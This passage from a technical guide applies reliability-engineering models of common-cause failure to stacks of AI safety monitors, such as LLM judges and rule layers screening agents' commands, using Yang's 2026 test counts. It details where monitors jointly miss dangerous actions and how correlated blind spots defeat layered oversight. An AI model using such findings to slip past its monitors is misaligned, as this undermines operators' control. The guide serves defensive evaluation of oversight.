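| Beta factor, in common-shock form | c + (1 − c)qᵏ | Miss rate, and J for a pair or a borrowed β | Two layers, or a cautious first estimate for more |
| Multiple Greek letter | βγp for three layers, βγδp for four | For each miss, how many other layers also missed | Three or four similar layers |
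| Alpha factor | mαₘp/(α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ) | Miss rate, and counts of events by number of layers missing | Incident records that omit successful checks |
| Basic parameter | Joint misses divided by dangerous actions tested | Every layer's verdict on every test action | A large test set, or layers that differ |
| Binomial failure rate | srᵏ + (1 − s)qᵏ | How often the shock occurs, including when no layer misses | A recognizable cause that layers often survive |
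| Multiple beta factor | β₂βp for three layers | Data on pairs, and a judgement about β₂ | No data on triple misses, or a voting rule |

Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, found 20 models related to the beta factor. They report that the original beta-factor model works well for two redundant components, but for larger groups it predicts lower reliability than plants have observed. The multiple Greek letter and multiple beta-factor models give more realistic results for those groups. A pessimistic first estimate is tolerable, so the beta factor is a sensible starting point even for four layers.

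If the company has enough test actions to count triple misses directly, it can get J for those three judges on that test set without a model. It needs a model when joint misses are too rare to count, when it wants to predict the effect of adding a fourth judge, or when some of the data has to come from elsewhere.

Most of these models also assume symmetry, meaning that every layer has the same failure rate and every combination of the same size is equally likely to fail together. That assumption is doubtful if two of the three judges run on the same base model. The test might then find 20 joint misses by those two alone and only five by each of the other pairs. The average is still 10 per pair, so γ and α₂ would not show the difference. The basic parameter model can keep a separate figure for each pair.

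Rausand's symmetry assumption also includes the condition that removing some components does not change how often the others fail. That is reasonable for judges that work separately. But if judge B reads judge A's verdict before giving its own, removing A may change B's miss rate, and the company would have to test the smaller stack again.

### Layers with different miss rates

Suppose that the same-model judge misses 20% of dangerous actions, the other developer's judge misses 5%, and a shared cause defeats both on 2% of dangerous actions. That 2% is a tenth of the same-model judge's misses and two-fifths of the other judge's, so the same c gives beta factors of 0.1 and 0.4. Applying the β of 0.4 to the same-model judge's 20% miss rate would give a c of 8%, which is more than the 5% that the other judge misses in total.

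If the company has measured J, it can avoid the ambiguity by solving for c directly:

c = (J − p₁p₂)/(1 − p₁ − p₂ + J)

With a J of 3%, c is 2.6%, which makes β about 0.13 for the same-model judge and 0.51 for the other. The difficulty arises when the company has no joint data and takes one β from another source. It then needs a convention for the miss rate to multiply by that β. One convention uses the lowest rate in the group. Rausand and Lundteigen use the geometric mean, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). With c settled, the joint miss rate is

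J = c + (p₁ − c)(p₂ − c)/(1 − c)

The choice makes a noticeable difference for the two judges:

| Convention | c | J |
|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 0 | 1.0% |
| β of 0.3 times the lowest miss rate | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Separate β for each judge (0.1 and 0.4) | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| β of 0.3 times the geometric mean | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| β of 0.3 times the highest miss rate | 6.0% | Impossible |

Using the geometric mean instead of the lowest rate doubles c and raises J by about half. Rausand and Lundteigen consider the geometric mean adequate when the failure rates are of the same order of magnitude, but warn that it may otherwise give unrealistic results. For two layers, c exceeds the lower miss rate when β is greater than the square root of the lower rate divided by the higher one. This limit is 0.5 for these judges, but only 0.2 for a rule layer that misses half of all dangerous actions combined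 with a judge that misses 2%. In the second case, a β of 0.3 would put c above the judge's total miss rate, which is impossible.

Using the lowest rate never causes this problem, and it gives β a clear meaning as the shared fraction of the better layer's misses. But it gives the smaller correction. Neither convention rests on evidence about language models, so the company should calculate J both ways and use the higher figure unless it exceeds the lowest miss rate in the group, here 5%, which is the maximum possible value of J.

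Separate beta factors are consistent only if β₁p₁ equals β₂p₂, since both must give the same c. Nero's method also assigns a β to each channel, but defines it as the probability that the channel fails once a common-cause event has occurred. This is r in the binomial failure rate model, with a different value for each layer. The method can work well for unequal judges. Suppose that 20% of dangerous actions have misleading names, which cause the same-model judge to miss 60% of those actions and the other judge to miss 20%. The names then produce a joint miss rate of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 2.4%.

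Nero proposes to take these values partly from the checklists in IEC 61508, but β there is a share of failures. In one of his examples, three channels each have a β of 0.05, and at least two fail in only 0.725% of common-cause events. In the ordinary beta-factor model, all three fail in every such event. A company that put published beta factors into Nero's formula could underestimate its joint misses by a factor of a hundred or more.

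Unequal miss rates also limit φ. If the same-model judge misses 20% of dangerous actions and the other judge misses 5%, their miss correlation cannot exceed 0.46, even if the same-model judge misses everything that the other does. A reported φ of 0.4 would mean that the same-model judge misses about 90% of the dangerous actions that get past the other, although 0.4 looks like a moderate correlation.

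### Failures per action and failures per hour

A judge's miss rate is a failure rate *per demand*, where each dangerous action is one demand. If the agent works twice as fast, the judge may miss twice as many actions a day, but p stays the same. A cloud account, by contrast, fails at some rate per hour whether or not the agent proposes anything, so the company must convert that rate into the probability that a dangerous action arrives during an outage.

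If staff notice outages at once, the fraction of time the cloud account is unavailable is roughly its hourly failure rate times the average outage duration. An account that fails once in 1,000 hours and stays down for two hours is unavailable 0.2% of the time. If the system runs commands without a verdict during an outage, 0.2% of dangerous actions pass both judges for that reason alone. If the judges jointly miss 4% of dangerous actions while the account is working, the total miss rate is 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.04, or about 4.2%.

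Some failures stay hidden until a test reveals them. For example, the rule layer might run on two servers, either of which can block a command, and a server might silently stop loading its rules. If each server fails in this way at a rate of λ per hour and staff test both every τ hours, a failed server stays broken for half the interval on average. It is therefore out of action for about λτ/2 of the time. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that two such channels are both down as

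[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

The first term is for independent failures and the second for shared ones. The first term is divided by 3, rather than the 4 that squaring λτ/2 would give, because both servers are most likely to be broken late in the interval. With one failure per 10,000 hours, weekly tests and a modest β of 0.1, the independent term is about 0.008% and the shared term is 0.084%, about 11 times as large.

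Testing the servers every day instead of every week would cut the shared term to a seventh of its value, because staff would find and repair each failure sooner. More frequent tests would not lower the judges' miss rate, because a misreading recurs until someone changes the model, the prompt or the evidence.

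## Estimating the parameters from test cases that several layers have judged

To estimate β, γ or the joint miss rate, the company needs a record of which layers missed which dangerous actions. It can produce one by showing every layer the same test cases:

1. Collect dangerous commands that fit the event the stack should prevent, and remove any notes that give away the right answer.
2. Show each command to every layer separately, with execution switched off. Record each verdict, including deferrals, and the exact model version that gave it.
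3. Score each verdict as a catch or a miss. Count the commands that each layer missed and the commands that each combination of layers missed together.
4. Calculate the parameters from these counts, with an interval for each.

Every layer has to judge every command, including those that another layer has already blocked. Production logs rarely contain all these verdicts, because a stack normally stops checking a command after the first block. The logs then contain a later layer's verdicts only on commands that got past the earlier ones, but the formula for β requires its miss rate on the full set.

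### A test of one rule layer and four judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five layers on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough that a layer should block them. One is a rule layer of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, Yang's own tool for intercepting agents' actions. The other four are judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

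The actions come from three collections. The internal one has 129 dangerous actions, which AgentTrust's developers used to tune the rules. The independent one has 344, which they wrote after freezing a version of the rules, but they then added rules for cases that the frozen version had missed. The external one has 87, mostly about cloud services, databases and software supply chains. A language model wrote these, and Yang kept only the cases where a human annotator who had not seen the labels agreed with the label.

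Yang scores every result twice, counting deferrals first as catches and then as misses:

| Layer | Misses if a deferral is a catch | Misses if a deferral is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 75 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 55 |
| Haiku | 59 | 76 |
| Opus | 59 | 61 |
| Sonnet | 95 | 107 |

The calculations below count deferrals as catches unless they specify otherwise.

Yang hid each action's written description from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the threat. Another judge, from DeepSeek, missed five of the external collection's dangerous actions without the descriptions and none with them. A company that leaves comments such as "deletes production data" in its test commands would therefore make its judges look much better than they are.

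The miss rates themselves don't transfer to another company. People or models wrote the actions as test cases, so they aren't mistakes that a working agent made, and nobody adapted them to get past these layers. All the judges used the same prompt template, and the Claude judges read ten actions at a time. When Yang reran 100 cases one at a time, about one verdict in ten changed. The study also didn't include a human layer.

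### Two judges

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, and they missed 29 together:

| | Opus missed | Opus caught |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku missed | 29 | 30 |
| Haiku caught | 30 | 471 |

If the judges were independent, they would share about 6 misses (59 × 59/560). With p = 10.5% and J = 5.2%, the miss correlation φ is 0.43.

For β, the common-shock formula has a convenient form when the data are counts. The number of misses with a shared cause is the number of joint misses, minus the product of the two judges' separate misses divided by the number of actions that both caught:

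29 − (30 × 30)/471 = 27.1

About two of the 29 joint misses are therefore coincidences, and β is 27.1/59, or 0.46. This is the earlier formula for c, multiplied by the number of cases.

An interval should accompany the estimate, but the textbook one (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) works badly for small counts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of language-model evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 cases, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every case right or every case wrong, the interval has zero width, which implies certainty. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software provides, or a simple Bayesian one.

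The Wilson interval for the joint miss rate of Haiku and Opus runs from 3.6% to 7.3%, or from 20 to 41 joint misses. If the company holds p fixed and converts both ends of the interval to β, the range is 0.29 to 0.69. Holding p fixed makes this range wider than necessary. A sample with more shared misses also has higher miss rates for both judges, and because β is a ratio, the two increases partly cancel.

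A better method is to draw 560 cases at random, with replacement, from the original 560, recalculate β, and repeat a few thousand times. A large-sample approximation to the result gives a range of about 0.34 to 0.58. β is well above zero by either method, but we can't distinguish a β of 0.4 from one of 0.5 with these data.

### A rule layer and a judge

The rule layer missed 75 actions and Opus missed 59. If the layers missed actions independently, we would expect 7.9 joint misses, and Yang found seven. The formula for c therefore gives a slightly negative number, so the best estimate of β is zero.

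Seven joint misses are too few to show that β really is zero. The Wilson interval for the joint miss rate extends to 2.6%, or about 14 joint misses. Entering that figure in the formula for c gives

c = (0.0256 − 0.134 × 0.105)/(1 − 0.134 − 0.105 + 0.0256) = 0.015

This is 14% of the judge's misses and 11% of the rule layer's, so the data are compatible with a β of up to about 0.14 for the judge. A cautious company would use that value instead of zero.

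Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that they generally have a lot of information about a component's total failure rate and very little about how often several components fail together.

The uncertainty is greater for judges that rarely miss, because they provide few misses from which to estimate β. These are also the judges for which β matters most. GPT-5.5 missed only eight actions, two of them together with the rule layer. Yang reports the association between layers as an *odds ratio*, which is 1 for independent layers and higher for layers that tend to miss the same cases. For GPT-5.5 and the rule layer, the 90% interval is 0.31 to 10. At the upper end, the two layers would share almost five of the judge's eight misses, which corresponds to a β of about 0.5.

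Pooling the three collections also makes the rule layer look more independent than it may be. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 external actions because its patterns don't cover their subject. Yang's correlations for the external collection imply that Opus missed only one of the 87, which the rule layer missed too. On the other 473 actions, the rule layer missed 29 and Opus missed 58. If those misses were independent, we would expect 3.6 joint misses, but there were six. Pooling hides this small excess because the two layers are weak on different subjects.

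The excess could easily be chance, but the upper limit for β on those 473 actions is about 0.19 instead of 0.14. After adjusting for the collection, Yang finds odds ratios of 1.7 to 4.0 for the four pairs that match the rule layer with a judge, none statistically significant. The company should likewise calculate its joint misses separately for each kind of command before pooling them.

To test formally for independence, Yang decided before the final data collection that an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2 would be close enough. None of the rule layer's four pairs passed. A looser criterion, a φ below 0.30, was uninformative because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also met it despite an odds ratio of 8.5. The study therefore found no detectable dependence between the rule layer and the judges on these actions, but it did not establish that they are independent.

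A test on other people's cases gives another reason for caution. Yang ran the rule layer and earlier Claude models on risky scripts from RedCode, a public benchmark, and every layer missed most of them. The rule layer's pairs with judges fell about halfway between total dependence and independence.

### Three judges

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 actions, and Sonnet missed 95. Haiku and Opus shared 29 misses, Haiku and Sonnet 43, and Opus and Sonnet 49. All three missed the same 26 actions.

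The pair counts include the triple misses, so the company must subtract 26 from each. This leaves 3, 17 and 23 actions that exactly two judges missed, a total of 43. The single misses are what remains of each judge's own count:

| Judge | All misses | Missed with one other judge | Missed with both others | Missed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 59 | 3 + 17 | 26 | 13 |
| Opus | 59 | 3 + 23 | 26 | 7 |
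| Sonnet | 95 | 17 + 23 | 26 | 29 |

The test therefore produced 49 single, 43 double and 26 triple misses. The judges' records contain 213 misses in total, of which 2 × 43 come from double misses and 3 × 26 from triple ones. The parameters of the multiple Greek letter model are therefore

β = (86 + 78)/213 = 0.77

γ = 78/(86 + 78) = 0.48

The average miss rate is 12.7%, and βγp gives 4.6%, which is 26 in 560.

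These raw values include misses that coincide by chance. Three independent judges with these miss rates would be expected to produce about one triple miss (560 × 0.105 × 0.105 × 0.170) and about 23 double misses. Their raw β would be about 0.23.

Subtracting 0.23 from 0.77 would overcorrect for chance, because the figure of 23 is calculated as if all 213 misses fell at random. If most of them have shared causes, few are left to coincide by chance. One correction is to suppose that each judge, each pair and the trio has its own independent cause of misses, and to solve for the probabilities that reproduce the counts. This gives a β of about 0.75 and a γ of about 0.45, with chance explaining roughly two of the 26 triple misses.

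The company needs the triple count because the pair counts don't determine it. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares several failure models set to the same pairwise β. The models agree on every pair of components and differ only in what they predict for larger groups. The common-shock model, fitted to the average pair of Yang's judges, predicts 38 triple misses instead of 26, which is impossible here because Haiku and Opus share only 29 misses.

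### What a layer adds

Yang summarizes each stack as a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent layers that would let through as many dangerous actions. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, this number is

n = ln J/ln g

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and J is 0.052, so n is 1.32, meaning that together they protect the company about as well as 1.32 independent judges would. For the rule layer and Opus, n is 2.06, slightly above 2 because they shared fewer misses than independent layers would. Across all pairs, n ranges from 1.21 to 1.57 for two judges and from 1.80 to 2.13 for the rule layer with one judge. When the DeepSeek judge is paired with each of the other four judges, n is between 1.31 and 1.43, so choosing another developer did not make the judges independent.

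Unlike the effective number of votes, n is the right exponent for joint misses, because it is defined by J = gⁿ. But n describes only the stack it was calculated from. Under the common-shock model with a β of 0.46, a stack made only of judges like Haiku and Opus could never be worth more than 1.35 layers, however many judges it had.

The measure also has a minimum that depends on how unequal the miss rates are. Two layers with equal miss rates that always fail together score 1. J can't exceed the better layer's miss rate, so if one layer is much better than the other, n exceeds 1 even when all of the better layer's misses are shared. On the external collection, with deferrals scored as misses, this minimum is 1.54 to 1.73 for the rule layer's pairs. A score of 1.75 there is poor evidence of independence, so Yang reports the minimum next to each value.

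The value of n also does not measure how good the layers are. On the external collection, the rule layer lets through about half of what its partner misses, regardless of how independent the two are.

To find out what a new layer is worth, the company has to count how many of the existing joint misses it catches. The table below starts with Haiku, Opus and Sonnet, which jointly miss 32 actions when deferrals count as misses, and adds one layer at a time:

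| Layer added to the three judges | Its own misses | Joint misses left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 19 |
| Rule layer | 78 | 4 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 62 | 4 |
| A blocklist of 50 patterns | 480 | 30 |

On its own, GPT-5.5 misses fewer actions than the rule layer, but it catches 13 of the 32, while the rule layer catches 28. The extra cloud rules reduce the rule layer's own misses by a fifth without changing the joint total. On the external collection, where nearly all the improvement occurred, all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. A team that judged the new rules by their accuracy alone would report progress even though this stack would be no safer.

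Accuracy also matters. The blocklist misses 86% of dangerous actions and removes only two joint misses. A useful layer must differ from the others and be reasonably good at catching the kind of action they miss.

All five layers missed the same two of the 560 actions, or one in 280, whether deferrals count as misses or catches. Multiplying the layers' individual miss rates gives one in about 26,000 if deferrals count as misses and one in about 280,000 if they count as catches. Two misses are too few for a precise estimate, but even the lower end of Yang's interval is far above both predictions.

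### Scoring deferrals

GPT-5.5 deferred on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than the other layers. Yang lists five conclusions that depend on how those deferrals count:

| Finding | Deferral is a catch | Deferral is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its miss correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which the rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
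| Joint misses it removes as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers in its pairs (the Claude pairs come to 1.21–1.32 and 1.22–1.32) | 1.40, 1.40, 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34, 1.44 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though the last two are closer to reductions. GPT-5.5 looks like the most accurate and most independent judge when deferrals count as catches, but an ordinary one when they count as misses.

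The layers look independent partly because of the statistic used. When deferrals count as catches, GPT-5.5 misses eight actions, and Opus misses six of the same eight. Their φ is only 0.25, because φ can't be high when one layer misses eight actions and the other misses 59. Yet β, the share of GPT-5.5's misses due to the shared cause, is about 0.72. When deferrals count as misses, φ rises to 0.40 but β falls to 0.45, so an analyst's conclusion about whether dependence had grown would depend on which statistic they recorded. The company should keep the four counts for each pair of layers so that it can calculate both.

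A deferral should count as a miss if nobody answers and the system runs the command. If a person reviews the action, the result depends on how often that person wrongly approves. The four judges jointly miss five actions on the lenient count, which treats deferrals as catches, and 19 on the strict count, which treats them as misses. In the other 14, at least one judge deferred and none blocked. If the reviewer wrongly approves a share m of those 14, the total number of misses is 5 + 14m, or 12 when m is one half.

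The company with the database should use the strict count for its judges. Its employee sees every command that the other layers let through, so a command reaches the employee whether a judge defers it or allows it. If the company counted a deferral as a catch and also counted the employee as a layer, it would count the employee's work twice. A deferral would deserve some credit if it made the employee look more carefully, but that benefit would appear as a lower miss rate for the employee on deferred commands.

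### Recording which model answered

Yang requested Opus 5 for all 112 batches of test actions. For 50 of them, the provider served the older Opus 4.8 instead. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the response field that names the model. The 59 misses attributed to Opus therefore come from two models.

The substitution was uneven, with Opus 4.8 answering for 79% of the dangerous actions in the external collection, 50% in the independent one and 32% in the internal one. A difference in Opus's results between collections could therefore reflect the actions or the model. Yang had planned to analyse only the version that answered most often, but this would have left 279 of the 560 actions, so the study uses all the batches and reports the smaller set as a check. Yang draws no conclusion about why the provider switched models.

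Different versions of a model can have very different miss rates. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 when Yang tested it later. Much of the difference may come from a stricter threshold, because Sonnet 4.6 also blocked or flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, while Sonnet 5 blocked or flagged four. The same version also gave different results when Yang changed how the test delivered the actions.

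The correlations were steadier. With deferrals scored as misses, φ between pairs of judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 in the main test and from 0.34 to 0.58 in a repeat with fixed versions, while φ between the rule layer and the judges stayed close to zero. If this holds elsewhere, the company could remeasure the miss rates after each update and keep the old φ as a provisional value. It should still repeat the joint test when it can, because the evidence comes from one study with mostly Claude judges.

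### How many dangerous cases a test needs

Suppose that two judges each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and the company wants to know whether β is 0.05 or zero. With a β of 0.05, c is 0.5% and the joint miss rate is 1.41%, against 1% for independent judges. The corresponding φ is

φ = β(1 − p)/(1 − βp) = 0.045

For independent judges, the estimate of φ from N cases has a standard error of about 1/√N. (Fisher's transformation, which *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* describes, gives nearly the same value, 1/√(N − 3).) To have an 80% chance of detecting the dependence at the usual 5% significance level, the true φ must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This requires

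N = (2.8/0.0452)² ≈ 3,800

The company therefore needs about 4,000 dangerous cases. With that many, it would expect 40 joint misses from independent judges and 56 from judges with a β of 0.05. Harmless cases don't count towards the total because they can't produce misses.

The number of cases required falls quickly as β rises. Detecting a β of 0.10 takes about 950 cases. By the same calculation, Yang's 560 cases could be enough to reliably detect a β of about 0.13 between two judges with 10% miss rates, which is close to the upper limit for the rule layer and Opus.

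If the judges miss only 2% of cases, the formula gives about 3,300 test cases for a β of 0.05. Independence predicts barely one joint miss in that many cases, so the formula's approximation is unreliable. A calculation with the Poisson distribution, which suits rare events, gives nearly 7,000. The extra cases are worth having because, at that miss rate, a β of 0.05 makes the joint miss rate more than three times what independence predicts.

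A test with no joint misses can be especially misleading. Across the 129 dangerous actions in Yang's internal collection, no judge missed an action that the rule layer also missed. When an event doesn't occur in N cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/N, which is 2.3% here. The rule layer's own miss rate was only 6.2%, so the result is compatible with a judge that misses more than a third of what the rule layer misses.

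All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. A company could reach 4,000 cases by writing 200 dangerous commands and having a model reword each one 20 times, but a judge that misreads one version will probably misread others. If what the company measures has a correlation of 0.3 between versions of the same command, the standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 4,000 cases then carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for such clusters still gives unreliable intervals in small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. The resampling method can also account for the clusters if the company draws whole commands, each with all its versions, instead of single cases.

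## Shared causes or shared hard cases: what data on pairs cannot show

The common-shock formula attributes every joint miss that chance doesn't explain to a shared cause. But layers with nothing in common can also miss the same actions, because some dangerous actions are harder to recognize than others. The *difficulty model* is based on this assumption.

The company with the database needs to know which account is more accurate. If its two judges miss the same commands because they run on similar models, it can replace one of them. If the commands are hard to judge, the replacement will probably miss them too. The two accounts also lead to very different forecasts for a stack with many judges.

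### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced the same question about *N-version programming*, a method from 1978. Several programmers write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. The system should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and had instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common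 faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
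| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

With independent failures, the expected number is only about 127, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026).

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Another shared fault came from overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. It made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 of the second program's failures were on inputs where the first also failed. A shared mistake can therefore cause almost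 no joint failures or many.

Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. One of their hypotheses was that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to make the same mistakes. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

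Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The agents wrote 48 versions in three programming languages that passed the 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common error was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

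These failures matched far more closely than the students' had. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. That pattern resembles a common shock that reached only some of the versions. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

### Why unrelated layers miss the same cases

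Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that program versions can fail together without any link between them. For each input, they defined θ as the share of the programs comparable programmers might write that would fail on it. For a safeguard stack, θ is the share of comparable judges that would miss a particular dangerous action.

Suppose that the company picks two judges at random from this population. On an action with difficulty θ, the first misses with probability θ, and so does the second, whatever the first one did. Both therefore miss with probability θ². Averaging over all dangerous actions gives

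p = E[θ]

J = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The last step is the definition of variance. Because a variance can't be negative, J is never below p², and it equals p² only if every action is equally hard. The judges are independent on each action but not on the set as a whole, because a miss by the first judge is a sign that the action was a hard one.

For example, suppose that half of the dangerous actions have a θ of 2% and the other half a θ of 18%. Each judge misses 10% overall. The joint miss rate is the average of 0.04% and 3.24%, or 1.64%, compared with 1% if the judges' misses were independent.

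The error from assuming independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, so it can be large even when the average miss rate is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a typical program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote needs 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

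In the 1986 counts, the average version failed on 702 inputs in a million, so p² in their equation is about 0.5 in a million. The two versions in a pair both failed on 13 inputs in a million, averaged over all 351 possible pairs. Almost all of the joint failure rate therefore comes from the variance term.

The common-shock model is a special case of the same equation, in which θ equals 1 on a share c of actions and q on the rest. The binomial failure rate model is another, with θ equal to r during a shock and q otherwise. The two accounts therefore use the same equation to calculate J for two judges, and differ only in the distribution of θ.

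Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over random choices of program, so a particular pair may do better or worse. A lack of data has also limited its practical use. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the result depends entirely on the variance of difficulty, which is so hard to estimate that the model is essentially conceptual. A company testing judges can estimate this variance more easily, as J − p², from a few thousand test actions. It is harder to estimate the rest of the distribution, which determines what happens with three or more judges.

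### When layers find different cases hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, what is hard for one layer is equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that programmers develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each case, and for methods A and B the joint miss rate is

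J = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the methods tend to fail on the same cases and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Littlewood and Miller concluded that versions built with different methods could in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of the company's dangerous commands use unusual calls to the cloud provider, and the other half act on databases with misleading names. A rule layer misses 18% of the first group and 2% of the second, while a judge misses 2% of the first and 18% of the second. Each misses 10% overall, but they both miss only 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of the commands. Two judges with the same weakness would both miss 1.64%.

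Different suppliers may use the same method. Ron and colleagues looked at 158 pairs of versions in which the two came from different coding agents and each failed at least once, and found that 87 of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Improving a layer can also make its misses more correlated with those of the other layers. The extra cloud rules that Yang tested gave the layers no new shared component, but they raised the rule layer's miss correlation with every judge on the external collection, from 0.18 to 0.27 for Sonnet. The judges already caught every additional action that those rules caught there, so the rule layer's remaining misses included a larger share of the actions that are hard for judges.

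### The same pair data, very different long stacks

With k similar layers, the difficulty model gives a joint miss rate of E[θᵏ]. A test on pairs determines E[θ] and E[θ²] but not the averages of higher powers of θ. The measured J therefore gives the joint miss rate for two judges without any choice of model, but a forecast for nine judges depends heavily on which model is used.

Ghanem and Al-Bander show this with judges that each miss 10% of cases and have a miss correlation of 0.44, the value they inferred for the nine-judge panel. They fit the common-shock model and also a model in which θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In the fitted curve, judges nearly always catch most cases, but a few cases defeat nearly every judge. They also fit a mixture in which 1% of cases defeat every judge with certainty. The table adds independence and a simple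 two-level distribution for comparison:

| Assumption about difficulty | 2 judges | 3 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case is equally hard (independence) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| Each judge misses 49% of the hardest fifth of cases and nothing else | 4.94% | 2.44% | 0.04% |
| Beta distribution | 4.94% | 3.20% | 0.94% |
| 1% of cases defeat every judge, beta distribution for the rest | 4.94% | 3.33% | 1.5% |
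| Common shock | 4.94% | 4.65% | 4.64% |

The last four rows have identical values for pairs, but for nine judges the highest value is more than 100 times the lowest. Even the lowest is hundreds of thousands of times the estimate that assumes independence.

The two models differ in how much another judge can add. Under the common-shock model, a third judge misses 94% of the cases that the first two missed, and later judges catch practically nothing. Under the beta distribution, the third judge misses 65% of those cases, and the ninth misses 88% of what the first eight missed. The joint miss rate under the beta distribution keeps falling toward zero as judges are added, and in a large panel, doubling the number of judges cuts it by slightly more than half.

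The common-shock floor is the highest that the pair data allow. To see why, let c be the share of cases that defeat every judge, which means that θ is 1 for them. The average of θ over the remaining cases is (p − c)/(1 − c), and the average of θ² is (J − c)/(1 − c). An average of squares can't be less than the square of the average, so

(J − c)(1 − c) ≥ (p − c)²

and therefore

c ≤ (J − p²)/(1 − 2p + J)

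The right-hand side is the common-shock formula for c. It gives the exact value only if all the remaining cases are equally hard, and the true floor may be anywhere from that value down to zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this criticism of their model to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations.

For similar judges, a β estimated from pairs is therefore an upper limit on the share of misses that no further judge of the same kind could catch. This weakens the case for replacing a panel of copies with one independent reviewer. In the nine-judge example, a single independent pair has a miss rate of 1%, which is far below the common-shock forecast of 4.64% but slightly above the beta model's 0.94%.

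### Testing both models on three judges

Three judges are the smallest panel that can separate the models. In Yang's test of Haiku, Opus and Sonnet on 560 dangerous actions, the average judge missed 71, the average pair shared 40.3 misses, and all three missed the same 26. The averages for single judges and pairs lead to these forecasts for the triple misses:

| Model | Triple misses in 560 |
|---|---|
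| Independence | 1 |
| Lowest possible for similar judges with these pair data | 23 |
| Beta-distributed difficulty | 29 |
| Common shock | 38 |
| Observed | 26 |

The difficulty model comes much closer, but the comparison treats the three judges as interchangeable even though their miss rates differ. Sonnet missed 95 actions, while Haiku and Opus missed 59 each. If we fit the common-shock model only to Haiku and Opus, the pair with equal miss rates, it predicts 27 triple misses, almost exactly the number observed.

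That version predicts too few shared misses for the other two pairs. If a cause that defeats all three judges accounts for the misses shared by Haiku and Opus, Sonnet should share about 31 misses with each of them, allowing for coincidences. It shared 43 with Haiku and 49 with Opus. A single common shock can therefore match either the number of misses shared by all three judges or the average number shared by a pair, but not both.

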